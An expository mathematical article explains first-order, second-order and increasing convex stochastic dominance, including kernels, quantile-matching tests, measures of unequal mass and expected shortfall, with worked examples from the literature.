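# First-order, second-order and increasing convex stochastic dominance, and their extension to measures of different total mass

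## What is compared: distributions, measures and kernels

Stochastic dominance is a family of rules for ranking uncertain outcomes when the decision maker's exact preferences are unknown. One distribution of outcomes ranks above another if everyone in a broad class of decision makers would weakly prefer it. Economists use these rules to compare investments and social policies, and much of the same mathematics applies to ranking sources of information.

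In the simplest case, one person chooses between two gambles. Expected-utility theory describes the person by a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the better gamble is the one with the higher expected value of u. An analyst often knows only the general shape of u. It presumably rises with money, and it may rise more and more slowly, which in this theory means that the person is risk-averse.

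### Why some pairs stay unranked

Suppose three gambles have payoffs in thousands of dollars. Sure pays 1 for certain, Coin pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and Bonus pays 1 or 2 with equal probability. Anyone who wants more money weakly prefers Bonus to Sure, because Bonus never pays less. But two people who want more money can disagree about Sure and Coin. With u(x) = √x, the expected utility is 1 for Sure and about 0.71 for Coin; with u(x) = x², it is 1 for Sure and 2 for Coin. Both functions increase with money, so a rule that requires everyone who wants more money to agree cannot rank Sure and Coin.

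Restricting the class to risk-averse people settles this pair in favour of Sure, but people in that class can still disagree about other pairs, such as Sure and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Someone with u(x) = x values the gamble at 9 and takes it. Someone with u(x) = min(x, 1), who has no use for money beyond the first thousand, values it at 0.9 and keeps Sure.

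The result is a partial order. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, define this as a relation that is transitive (if Z is above Y and Y above X, then Z is above X), reflexive (everything is weakly above itself) and antisymmetric (two distributions that are each above the other are the same). A partial order need not rank every pair. An unranked pair is different from a tie, since each member of the class may strongly prefer one of the two distributions.

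Requiring unanimity can rule out many comparisons. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2014) point out in *Partial Stochastic Dominance* that everyone who prefers more to less can agree on how to rank two normal distributions only if their variances are equal. They compare a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to one with mean 5 and variance 0.5. The second looks better by any practical standard, but its tails are thinner, so the first is more likely to exceed some extreme value larger than 10. The probabilities there are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish from zero, but they still prevent a unanimous ranking.

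### Measures, mass and mean

A measure μ assigns a non-negative weight to each set of outcomes. When there are finitely many outcomes, μ can be written as a list of weights. For example, μ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) puts weight 0.1 on outcome 0, 0.2 on outcome 1 and 0.3 on outcome 2. The mass of μ, written |μ|, is its total weight, here 0.6. A probability distribution is a measure of mass 1. The mean of μ is the average outcome after rescaling μ to mass 1, here (0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 4/3.

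Masses other than 1 arise when some of the probability has already been removed. In *Persuading while Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) study a sender who gradually learns whether a product is good while trying to persuade others to adopt it. Each recommendation to adopt removes some probability from the process, leaving a measure of smaller mass.

A sub-measure of μ is a measure φ with φ(B) ≤ μ(B) for every set B. The measure φ = (0, 0.1, 0.3) is a sub-measure of μ, with mass 0.4 and mean 1.75. The measure (0, 0, 0.4) has the same mass but isn't a sub-measure, because μ has a mass of only 0.3 at outcome 2. Kamihigashi and Stachurski call a sub-measure a "component".

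A measure can be summarised by its distribution function F(x), which is the weight at x or below, or by its tail weight at x, which is the weight at x or above. For μ, the distribution function is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 at the three outcomes and the tail weight is 0.6, 0.5, 0.3. Comparing either summary gives the same result for probability distributions, since higher tail weights everywhere mean a lower distribution function everywhere. This no longer holds when the total masses differ. The sub-measure φ above has tail weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, none higher than μ's, but its distribution function, 0, 0.1, 0.4, is also lower than μ's. Arieli and colleagues therefore state first-order dominance between measures in terms of tail weights.

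Classes of decision makers correspond to classes of functions. A function f is increasing if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, so flat stretches count as increasing. It is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if that line never passes above it. Risk-averse people have concave utility. On outcomes between 0 and 2:

| Function | Values at 0, ½, 1, 2 | Increasing? | Shape |
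|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | yes | convex and concave |
| x² | 0, 0.25, 1, 4 | yes | convex |
| √x | 0, 0.71, 1, 1.41 | yes | concave |
| max(x − 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes | convex |
| min(x, 1) | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | yes | concave |
| distance from 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 1 | no | convex |
| 1 if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | yes | neither |

The expectation of a function under a probability distribution is the sum of the function's values times their weights, or an integral when outcomes are continuous. The same definition applies, without rescaling, to a measure of any other mass. Under μ, the step function in the bottom row sums to 0.5, the tail weight at 1.

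### Kernels

A kernel is a rule that sends each point x to a probability distribution. Applied to a measure, it divides the weight at every point in the prescribed shares and adds up what arrives. Arieli and colleagues write σ∘μ for the result of applying the kernel σ to μ:

(σ∘μ)(B) = ∫ σ(x)(B) dμ(x).

On finitely many points the integral is a sum. The new weight at y is the weight at each x times the share that x sends to y, added over all x. Here is a kernel on three points, next to the measure μ from before:

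| From | Weight of μ | Share to 0 | Share to 1 | Share to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

- Outcome 0 receives 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.15.
- Outcome 1 receives 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.15.
- Outcome 2 receives 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.3.

The result is (0.15, 0.15, 0.3). Its mass is still 0.6 because the shares in every row add up to 1, but its mean has dropped from 4/3 to 1.25. Rothschild and Stiglitz write the same calculation as a matrix product, g = fC, where the row vector f holds the old weights, C holds the shares and g holds the new weights. Applying one kernel after another means multiplying their matrices.

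That kernel was arbitrary. The theory of dominance rests mostly on two special kinds.

An upward kernel never moves weight to a lower outcome. The name comes from Mosler and Scarsini's *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (1991); Arieli and colleagues use "FOSD kernel", short for first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a kernel that moves half the weight at 0 to 1 and half the weight at 1 to 2, and leaves the weight at 2 in place, turns μ into (0.05, 0.15, 0.4). The tail weights go from 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 to 0.6, 0.55, 0.4, and the mean rises to about 1.58.

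A mean-preserving kernel sends each x to a distribution with mean x. Rothschild and Stiglitz describe this as replacing some of a lottery ticket's prizes with further lottery tickets, each with an expected value equal to the prize it replaces. If the only outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, weight at 0 must stay there, since no other distribution on these points has mean 0, and weight at 2 must stay for the same reason. Any weight that leaves 1 must go in equal amounts to 0 and 2. Moving all of it turns μ into (0.2, 0, 0.4), whose mean is again 4/3.

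Arieli and colleagues use "probability kernel" to mean a mean-preserving kernel, whereas most of the mathematical literature uses the term for any kernel. Some of their statements are false if the term is read in its usual sense.

Applying an upward kernel and then a mean-preserving one generally gives a kernel of neither kind. For example, if all the weight at 0 moves to 1, and then all the weight at 1 splits equally between 0 and 2, the combined kernel is not upward, because some weight that began at 1 ends at 0. It is also not mean-preserving, because the weight that began at 0 ends with an average position of 1. Arieli and colleagues build their domination relation from this sequence of steps, but require only that the result be a sub-measure of the dominating measure.

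### Two definitions of the same order

Mosler and Scarsini describe two ways to define an order on distributions. The first uses a class of functions and places Y above X if every function in the class has at least as high an expectation under Y as under X. The second uses a class of kernels and relates two distributions if some kernel in the class turns one into the other. This second relation is reflexive and transitive if the class contains the identity kernel and is closed under composition.

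Reversing the order of outcomes turns an upward kernel into a downward one. For probability distributions with bounded outcomes, all the expectations exist, and the orders pair up as follows.

| Order | Class of functions | Kernels that connect the pair |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | increasing | upward, from the lower to the higher |
| Convex | convex | mean-preserving, from the lower to the higher |
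| Increasing convex | increasing and convex | upward then mean-preserving, from the lower to the higher |
| Second-order | increasing and concave | downward then mean-preserving, from the higher to the lower |

One direction of the equivalence is easy. Suppose an upward kernel turns X into Y, and f is increasing. The kernel moves each point x only to points y ≥ x, where f(y) ≥ f(x), so the average of f over those points is at least f(x). Averaging over the distribution of X gives E[f(Y)] ≥ E[f(X)]. If the kernel is mean-preserving and f is convex, the same bound holds at each x by Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

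The converse is much harder to prove, because it requires deriving a kernel's existence from inequalities between expectations alone. Mosler and Scarsini obtain it from a theorem in Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965). They also note that the converse does not hold for every order, since some orders defined by comparing the probabilities of a family of sets have no kernel version.

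Both definitions are useful. With functions, a single example is enough to refute a ranking. The function √x proves that Coin isn't above Sure in the first-order sense, and x² proves that Sure isn't above Coin. Proving a ranking with functions would require checking infinitely many of them, but one kernel is enough. The kernel that splits outcome 1 evenly between 0 and 2 turns Sure into Coin, which proves that every convex function has at least as high an expectation under Coin as under Sure.

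### Which way is up

Y is "above" X, meaning preferred or larger, when the functions that define the order have at least as high an expectation under Y as under X. This convention puts the same two gambles in opposite positions in different orders. Coin is above Sure in the convex order but below it in the second-order sense. Rothschild and Stiglitz write the riskier distribution as the larger one, so in their notation risk-averse people prefer the smaller distribution.

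Whether a spread is good or bad depends on what the numbers represent. If they are amounts of money, a mean-preserving spread is worse for a risk-averse chooser. But the numbers can also be posteriors, the probabilities someone assigns to a state of the world after seeing a signal. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A worthless signal leaves the probability of "good" at 1/2, while a perfect one moves it to 0 or 1, each half the time. This is the change from Sure to Coin on a scale half as large, but here the spread is an improvement. Beliefs near 0 or 1 make it easier to act well, so anyone with a decision to make does at least as well with the perfect signal (the simplest case of Blackwell's theorem on comparing experiments).

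Arieli and colleagues note in a footnote that when one distribution of posteriors is above another in the Blackwell order, every increasing concave function has a weakly lower expectation under the higher distribution. This reverses the ranking used in portfolio choice, so applying that ranking to signals would put them in the wrong order.

### Where the orders come from

Kamihigashi and Stachurski quote the remark that first-order dominance "has been independently discovered too many times for an exhaustive listing." They trace its basic properties to Lehmann's *Ordered Families of Distributions* (1955), which sought to make precise the notion that a larger parameter goes with larger values of the random variable. Quirk and Saposnik brought the idea into economics in 1962. In 1969 Hadar and Russell, and separately Hanoch and Levy, published the second-order rule for risk-averse choosers.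 A year later Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for distributions with equal means: adding noise, being worse for every risk-averse person, and shifting weight from the centre to the tails by repeated spreads. Having greater variance is not equivalent to these. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in one of the paper's lemmas, in a comment also titled *Increasing Risk*, without changing its conclusions. The kernel view developed separately, from Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s to Strassen, who derived the theorem of Blackwell, Stein, Sherman and Cartier from a more general result. Strassen also found the conditions under which a sequence of distributions can be the successive distributions of a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present one. Each step of a martingale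 is a mean-preserving kernel.

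## Testing first-order dominance and building the upward kernel

First-order dominance assumes only that people prefer more to less. On the real line it has three equivalent tests, which Aubrun and Nechita bring together in *Stochastic Domination for Iterated Convolutions and Catalytic Majorization* (2007). Y is above X if any one of these holds:

1. P(Y ≥ x) ≥ P(X ≥ x) for every x.
2. E[f(Y)] ≥ E[f(X)] for every increasing function f for which both expectations exist.
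3. An upward kernel turns X into Y.

Aubrun and Nechita state the third condition in terms of a coupling, which is a pair of random variables on the same probability space, the first distributed like X and the second like Y. The condition requires a coupling in which the first never exceeds the second. Such a coupling gives an upward kernel, which sends x to the conditional distribution of Y given X = x. Conversely, an upward kernel gives such a coupling if we draw X and then draw Y from the distribution that the kernel assigns to X.

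### Why the tests agree

It is enough to show that 3 implies 2, 2 implies 1 and 1 implies 3. The averaging argument for upward kernels proves the first implication. For the second, let f be the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x. Its expectation is the tail weight at x, so condition 1 is a special case of condition 2.

To prove the third implication, we construct a kernel by matching quantiles. Let F and G be the distribution functions of X and Y. For t between 0 and 1, let F⁻¹(t) be the smallest x with F(x) ≥ t, and define G⁻¹(t) in the same way. Condition 1 means that G(x) ≤ F(x) for every x, so any x with G(x) ≥ t also has F(x) ≥ t. Therefore G⁻¹(t) ≥ F⁻¹(t) for every t.

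Both distributions can be built from one number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. F⁻¹(U) is at most x exactly when U ≤ F(x), which happens with probability F(x). So F⁻¹(U) has the distribution of X, G⁻¹(U) has the distribution of Y, and G⁻¹(U) is never below F⁻¹(U). If F is continuous, the kernel sends x to G⁻¹(F(x)). If X has positive weight at x, F⁻¹ equals x on a whole interval of levels, and the kernel spreads the weight at x over the values of G⁻¹ on that interval.

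This also explains why normal distributions with different variances are never ranked. For normal distributions with means m and m′ and standard deviations s and s′, quantile matching sends x to m′ + (s′/s)(x − m). If s ≠ s′, this line's slope is not 1, so it lies below x on one side and some weight moves down. Quantile matching always moves weight up when the pair is ranked, so no upward kernel exists here.

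### Matching weight from the top down

For finitely many outcomes, quantile matching becomes a short procedure:

1. Sort the outcomes of X and of Y from highest to lowest, with their weights.
2. Take the highest outcome x of X and the highest outcome y of Y that still have unmatched weight. If y is below x, stop: Y isn't above X.
3. Otherwise match as much weight as both have left, and subtract that amount from each.
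4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until X has no weight left. Then divide each amount that left x by the original weight at x, which gives the shares in the kernel.

Let X be equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5, and Y equally likely to be 2, 3 or 7. The tail weights confirm that Y is above X:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail weight of X | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tail weight of Y | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

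The procedure matches 5 with 7, 3 with 3 and 1 with 2, and the kernel moves each outcome to its match. When both distributions have the same number of equally likely outcomes, as here, the test amounts to comparing two sorted lists entry by entry.

When the weights are unequal, the kernel may have to split the weight at one point among several others. Suppose X has weight 0.6 at 1 and 0.4 at 4, while Y has 0.3 at 2, 0.2 at 4 and 0.5 at 6. All the weight at 4 moves to 6, along with 0.1 from 1. Of the remaining 0.5 at 1, 0.2 moves to 4 and 0.3 moves to 2. So the kernel sends 4 to 6 with probability 1, and sends 1 to 2, 4 and 6 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

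If the procedure stops early, Y does not dominate X. It stops when some x still has weight but the best remaining y is below x. By then, all of Y's weight at x or above has been matched with X's weight at x or above, and some of X's weight there is left over. X therefore has a larger tail weight at x than Y does, so someone who cares only about reaching at least x strictly prefers X.

The kernel needn't be unique. In the last example, half the weight at 4 could stay there, and more of the weight at 1 could go to 6. But all upward kernels between a given pair move weight the same average distance, E[Y] − E[X], because nothing moves down. Juillet (2014), in *Stability of the shadow projection and the left-curtain coupling*, notes that no coupling of any kind has a smaller average distance. Two different distributions with the same finite mean are never ranked by first-order dominance, because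 an upward kernel between them would move weight an average distance of zero and so leave everything in place.

### Measures of different mass

For two measures on [0, 1], Arieli and colleagues place μ above λ if μ([x, 1]) ≥ λ([x, 1]) for every x. Taking x = 0 shows that μ must have at least as much mass as λ. Extra mass alone can place one measure above another. For example, nLab's *stochastic order* notes that twice a measure is always above the measure itself.

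Equivalently, μ dominates λ when an upward kernel sends λ to a sub-measure of μ. Arieli and colleagues leave the proof of this equivalence to the reader. One proof adds the missing weight, |μ| − |λ|, to λ at an artificial outcome below 0. The masses are now equal and the tail weights on [0, 1] are unchanged, so quantile matching gives an upward kernel from the enlarged λ to μ. Restricted to the original λ, this kernel produces a sub-measure of μ. Conversely, if an upward kernel sends λ to a sub-measure of μ, then μ dominates λ, because the kernel never lowers a tail weight and μ has at least the tail weights of any of its sub-measures.

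The top-down procedure needs no change. It ends when λ runs out and leaves some of the lowest weight of μ unused. For example:

| Outcome | Weight of λ | Weight of μ | Tail weight of λ | Tail weight of μ | Part of μ filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Outcome 1 has room for 0.3. The 0.1 that λ already has there and 0.2 from outcome 1/2 fill it, and the remaining 0.1 stays at 1/2. So the kernel sends 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. Matching from the bottom up would have failed immediately, because it pairs 1/2 with 0. μ is above λ even though its mean is 0.4 and the mean of λ is 0.625, because the unused weight at 0 lowers the mean of μ without affecting the ranking.

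The class of functions has to shrink to the non-negative increasing ones. The constant function −1 is increasing, but it integrates to −1 under μ and −0.4 under λ, so it would count the extra mass against μ. A non-negative f can't do this. Its integral is

∫ f dμ = ∫₀^∞ μ({f > s}) ds,

and if f is increasing, each set {f > s} is an upper interval, on which μ has at least as much weight as λ. In the other direction, the step functions that recover the tail weights are themselves non-negative. With both constants 1 and −1 in the class, only measures of equal mass could be ranked, and Kamihigashi and Stachurski do require equal mass in their definition.

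Juillet proves the step from functions to kernels without an artificial outcome. Let μ* be the rightmost sub-measure of μ with mass |λ|, meaning the one that is above all others of that mass, and let c be its lowest outcome. For any increasing f,

∫ f dλ ≤ f(c)|λ| + ∫ max(f − f(c), 0) dλ ≤ f(c)|λ| + ∫ max(f − f(c), 0) dμ = ∫ f dμ*.

The second inequality uses only a non-negative increasing function, but the conclusion holds for every increasing f, so λ is below μ* in the ordinary equal-mass sense. (Juillet's definition of the order has "non-increasing" where the proof needs "non-decreasing".) Arieli and colleagues still need a weaker relation for their main argument, because first-order dominance can fail after one step of a random walk.

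### Crossing distribution functions

Let X be equally likely to be 2 or 4, and Y equally likely to be 1 or 6. The tail weight at 2 is 1 for X and 1/2 for Y, but at 5 it is 0 for X and 1/2 for Y. The distribution functions cross, so neither distribution first-order dominates the other. Y has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3, but someone who needs at least 2 strictly prefers X.

When Y is above X, every quantile of Y is at least as high as the same quantile of X, and so is the mean if it exists. A higher mean or a single higher quantile is not enough to show that Y is above X. In an example from Aubrun and Nechita, one distribution has weight 0.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 2, and the other has 0.8 at 1 and 0.2 at 3. Neither dominates the other, because the first has the higher median, 2 against 1, and the second has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1.2.

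Repeating the gambles can change this. If each is played twice, independently, the total from the second dominates the total from the first. The same holds for every even number of plays, but for odd numbers it holds only from nine onwards. Aubrun and Nechita also show how to construct, for any chosen number of plays, a pair of gambles that can't be ranked until after that many, so checking a few repetitions can't rule out a later ranking.

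It is possible to measure how close a pair comes to being ranked. Kamihigashi and Stachurski show that the highest probability of X ≤ Y that any coupling can achieve is

1 − sup (G(x) − F(x)),

where the supremum is over all x. For {2, 4} against {1, 6} this is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 with the roles reversed. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measuring Degree of Stochastic Dominance*, prove that no other measure satisfies their three axioms. But the axioms tie the measure closely to the probability of X ≤ Y, and payoffs may matter too. Suppose X pays 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, while Y pays 0.99 for certain. Their measure gives 0.01, since Y almost always falls short of X, though only by 0.01. A rival measure, the share of the outcome range over which the distribution functions stay in the right order before they first cross, gives 0.99. Someone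 worried about ruin may well find the second number more useful.

Kamihigashi and Stachurski cite Davidson and Duclos (2013) for the result that, when the distributions are continuous, no sample allows a statistician to reject non-dominance in favour of dominance over the whole range. Both distribution functions approach 0 or 1 near the ends of the range, and a crossing there is too small to detect, so failing to find one does not prove dominance.

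### Outcomes with several dimensions

Suppose an outcome is a pair of scores, for health and income, and one outcome is above another if it is at least as good on both. Some outcomes are now incomparable, so there is no single sorted list to match from the top. Comparing tail weights is also no longer equivalent to comparing distribution functions.

Let X and Y be pairs of scores, where X is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability and Y is (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. The joint distribution function at (a, b) is the probability that the first score is at most a and the second is at most b. Comparing these functions favors Y, because its function is never higher than that of X and is lower at (0, 0). Comparing joint tail weights, the probabilities of scoring at least a and at least b, favors X, because the weight for Y is never higher and is lower at (1, 1). Neither dominates the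 other, since someone who needs both scores to be 1 prefers X and someone who needs at least one score to be 1 prefers Y.

Passing both comparisons isn't enough either. If X has equal weights on (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and Y has equal weights on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), then at every grid point Y has a distribution function no higher than X's and a joint tail weight no lower. But no upward kernel exists, because the weights at (1, 1) and (0, 2) can each go only to (2, 2), which has room for only one of them.

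The correct test uses upper sets. An upper set contains, along with any point, every point above it. Y is above X if Y puts at least as much weight as X on every upper set. In the last example, the outcomes whose scores add up to 2 or more form an upper set, on which X has weight 2/3 and Y only 1/3, so Y fails the test. On the line, upper sets are upper intervals, so the test only compares tail weights. A 3-by-3 grid has 20 upper sets, counting the empty set and the whole grid, and a 10-by-10 grid has 184,756, so searching for a kernel by linear programming is often easier in practice.

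Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, give the general theorem. It applies to complete separable metric spaces, which include Euclidean space of any dimension, with a closed partial order, meaning that limits of ordered pairs are still ordered. On such a space the following are equivalent:

- Y has at least as much weight as X on every (measurable) upper set.
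- Every bounded increasing function has at least as high an expectation under Y.
- Some coupling has X ≤ Y with probability 1.
- An upward kernel turns X into Y.

To test first-order dominance, it is enough to check closed upper sets. *The stochastic order of probability measures on ordered metric spaces* (2017) shows this by noting that every upper set has a compact subset with almost all of its weight, and that the points at or above that compact subset form a closed upper set. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Realizable Monotonicity* (Fill and Machida, 2001) proves the easy half of the theorem in one line. If X ≤ Y always, then Y is in every upper set that contains X, so each upper set has at least as much weight under Y as under X.

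The hard half is usually called Strassen's theorem. Juillet points out that Strassen's paper covers this application in only two lines, and *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls the name "formally misleading". Lindvall (1999) gives a full proof in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* and notes that the order need not be antisymmetric, so two different outcomes may count as equally good.

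The theorem also holds for measures of any common mass, which is how *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) states it. As on the line, adding a worst outcome extends it to unequal masses. In this form, λ(U) ≤ μ(U) for every upper set U if and only if an upward kernel sends λ to a sub-measure of μ.

On the line, a single uniform draw U couples a whole family of distributions at once, with every ranked pair in the right order. Fill and Machida show that this can fail on a partially ordered set, even for four distributions on four points. The points form a diamond, with x at the bottom, w at the top, and y and z incomparable between them. The distributions are uniform on {x, y}, {x, w}, {y, z} and {y, w}. The first is below the second and third, and both of those are below the fourth, so each ranked pair has an upward kernel. Suppose one joint draw kept all of them in order. Half the time the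 first draw is y, which forces the second to be w, the third to be y and the fourth to be w. Since the third draw is y only half the time, it must be z the rest of the time, which also forces the fourth to be w. The fourth draw would then always be w, although its distribution gives w a probability of only 1/2.

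## Comparing risks with second-order dominance

First-order dominance leaves many pairs unranked because people who want more money can still disagree about risk. Second-order dominance considers only those who are also averse to risk. Y is above X if E[u(Y)] ≥ E[u(X)] for every increasing concave function u for which both expectations exist. Since fewer people have to agree, this order ranks every pair that first-order dominance ranks, and some others. It can rank two normal distributions with different variances, for example. As Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) note in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, one normal distribution is above another exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance at least as low. (If the numbers are losses instead of payoffs, the same comparison becomes the increasing convex order.)

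Comparing means and worst outcomes can rule out a ranking. The dominant distribution can't have the lower mean, because u(x) = x is increasing and concave. It also can't have the lower worst outcome. If X always pays at least m and Y sometimes pays less than m, someone with u(x) = min(x, m) strictly prefers X, so Y can't dominate X.

### The test on integrated distribution functions

A person with utility min(x, t) wants money up to a target t and has no use for more. This utility equals t minus the deficit max(t − x, 0), so if Y is above X, the average deficit below t is no larger under Y than under X. The average deficit is also the area under the distribution function F of X up to t:

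E[max(t − X, 0)] = ∫₋∞ᵗ F(s) ds.

To see why, note that an outcome x below t raises the distribution function at every point from x to t, and so adds an area of t − x per unit of weight. If G is the distribution function of Y, the test for Y above X is therefore

∫₋∞ᵗ G(s) ds ≤ ∫₋∞ᵗ F(s) ds for every t.

Checking these capped utilities is enough, because every other increasing concave utility is a mixture of them. Suppose the outcomes are x₁ < … < xₙ. Let sᵢ be the slope of u between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, and set sₙ = 0. At every outcome,

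u(x) = constant + Σ (sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ) min(x, xᵢ), summed over i = 2, …, n.

The slopes of a concave function never rise, and those of an increasing function are never negative, so no coefficient in the sum is negative. Therefore, if Y has at least as high an expectation for each capped utility, it also does for u. A limiting argument gives the same result for continuous distributions.

First-order dominance requires G ≤ F at every point. Here G may exceed F at some points, provided that G has fallen short of F by at least as much area at lower outcomes. Let X be equally likely to be 0, 4 or 8, and Y equally likely to be 2, 3 or 8. The distribution functions cross, since the probability of getting 3 or less is 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y. But Y passes the second-order test:

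| Target t | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deficit under X | 0 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Average deficit under Y | 0 | 1 | 11/3 |

Three targets are enough here, because only the outcomes of the lower distribution, X, need to be checked. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) checks the outcomes of both distributions. Between neighbouring outcomes of X, the average deficit under X is linear in t, while the average deficit under Y is convex. If Y's deficit is no larger at both ends of the interval, it is therefore no larger in between. Above the highest outcome of X, X's deficit grows at rate 1 and Y's can grow no faster, so Y's remains no larger.

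### The test by expected shortfall

Expected shortfall at level p is the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes:

ES_p(X) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ F⁻¹(s) ds.

Y is above X exactly when ES_p(Y) ≥ ES_p(X) for every p in (0, 1]. At p = 1 this compares the means, and as p approaches 0 it compares the worst outcomes. In the example, the averages of the worst third, the worst two thirds and the whole distribution are 0, 2 and 4 for X, and 2, 2.5 and about 4.33 for Y.

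Banks and insurers usually apply expected shortfall to losses, where it is the average of the largest losses and a smaller number is better. Pichler (2024), in *Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance*, calls it the average value-at-risk. (The sign conventions are easy to confuse: Pichler and Guan and colleagues each print one of these second-order inequalities the wrong way round.)

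Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, derive the test by expected shortfall from a duality in convex analysis. The two quantities satisfy

p · ES_p(X) = max over t of (pt − E[max(t − X, 0)]).

If Y's average deficit is at most X's at every target, the expression in brackets is at least as large for Y as for X at every t, so its maximum is also at least as large for Y. A matching formula recovers the average deficits from the expected shortfalls, so the converse also holds.

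The test on distribution functions is easier to use when F and G have simple formulas, or when there are few outcomes with uneven weights. Expected shortfall is easier when each distribution is a list of n equally likely outcomes, such as past returns. We can then sort each list from worst to best and compare the running totals, which are 0, 4 and 12 for X and 2, 5 and 13 for Y. Expected shortfall also suits portfolio selection, because several of the resulting problems can be written as linear programs, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show.

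For discrete distributions, Pichler shows that checking finitely many levels p is enough. These can be the cumulative probabilities of the higher distribution. Between two neighbouring levels, p · ES_p is linear for the higher distribution and convex for the lower one, so any violation there would also occur at one of the two levels.

### Three equivalent meanings of "riskier"

When two distributions have the same mean, second-order dominance compares risk alone. For X and Y with equal means and outcomes in a bounded interval, Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that the following are equivalent:

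- Every risk-averse person weakly prefers X, meaning that E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every concave u.
- Y has more weight in the tails, in the sense that mean-preserving spreads, which move weight outwards without changing the mean, turn X into Y. In general this may require a limit of such spreads.
- Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z is noise with E[Z | X] = 0.

In all three cases X is above Y in the second-order sense. The utility functions in the first condition don't have to be increasing. If u is concave on finitely many outcomes, u(x) + kx is increasing for a large enough k, and kx has the same expectation under both distributions.

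The proof shows that each condition implies the next, and that the last implies the first. If Y is X plus noise, risk-averse people prefer X by Jensen's inequality. This includes people with capped utilities, whose preference gives the inequality between the integrated distribution functions. Given that inequality, we can build Y from X by spreads. Each spread is a mean-preserving kernel, and so is the composition of several spreads. The noise Z is the amount by which this composite kernel moves each outcome.

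The third condition concerns only the distributions of X and Y, which may be payoffs of unrelated gambles, so Y − X need not itself be noise of this kind. The noise must have mean zero at each value of X, which is stronger than being uncorrelated with X. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Z is 1/4, −1/2 and 1/4 in those three cases. Z has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X, but X + Z is −3/4, −1/2 or 5/4. The worst outcome rises from −1 to −3/4, so some risk-averse people prefer X + Z to X.

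Much of the mathematics is older. For two lists of n equally likely outcomes with the same total, a mean-preserving kernel from X to Y is a square table of shares in which every row and column adds up to 1, and each outcome of X is a weighted average of the outcomes of Y. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved that such a table exists exactly when the running totals of X, added from the smallest outcome up, are never below those of Y. Strassen's theorem extends this result to all distributions with finite means. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in a 1972 addendum that some of their equivalences were already known outside economics.

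If the means differ, the noise may also lower the mean. Y is above X exactly when X has the distribution of W + Z, where W has the distribution of Y and E[Z | W] ≤ 0. In terms of kernels, one kernel moves weight down and then a second spreads it out without changing the mean. For example, one can get from {2, 3, 8} to {0, 4, 8} by lowering the 8 to 7, which reduces the mean to 4, and then applying a mean-preserving kernel.

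### Building the kernel by transfers

Abe gives a simple way to turn X into Y when both have finitely many outcomes and the same mean. Each step takes weight from one outcome b and sends it to two others, a below b and c above it. To preserve the mean, a fraction (c − b)/(c − a) of the weight must go to a and the rest to c. The procedure is:

1. Let a be the lowest outcome that has less weight than it has under Y.
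2. Let b be the lowest outcome that has more weight than it has under Y.
3. Let c be the lowest outcome above b that has less weight than it has under Y.
4. Move as much weight from b to a and c as possible without taking any of the three past its weight under Y.
5. Repeat until the distribution is that of Y.

Each step brings at least one outcome to its final weight, so the procedure must end. If no suitable a < b < c remains and the distribution is not yet Y, then Y is not a mean-preserving spread of X.

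Let X be equally likely to be 2 or 4, and Y equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. Both have mean 3. Three transfers turn X into Y:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Move 1/2 from 2 to 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Move 1/3 from 4 to 1 and 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
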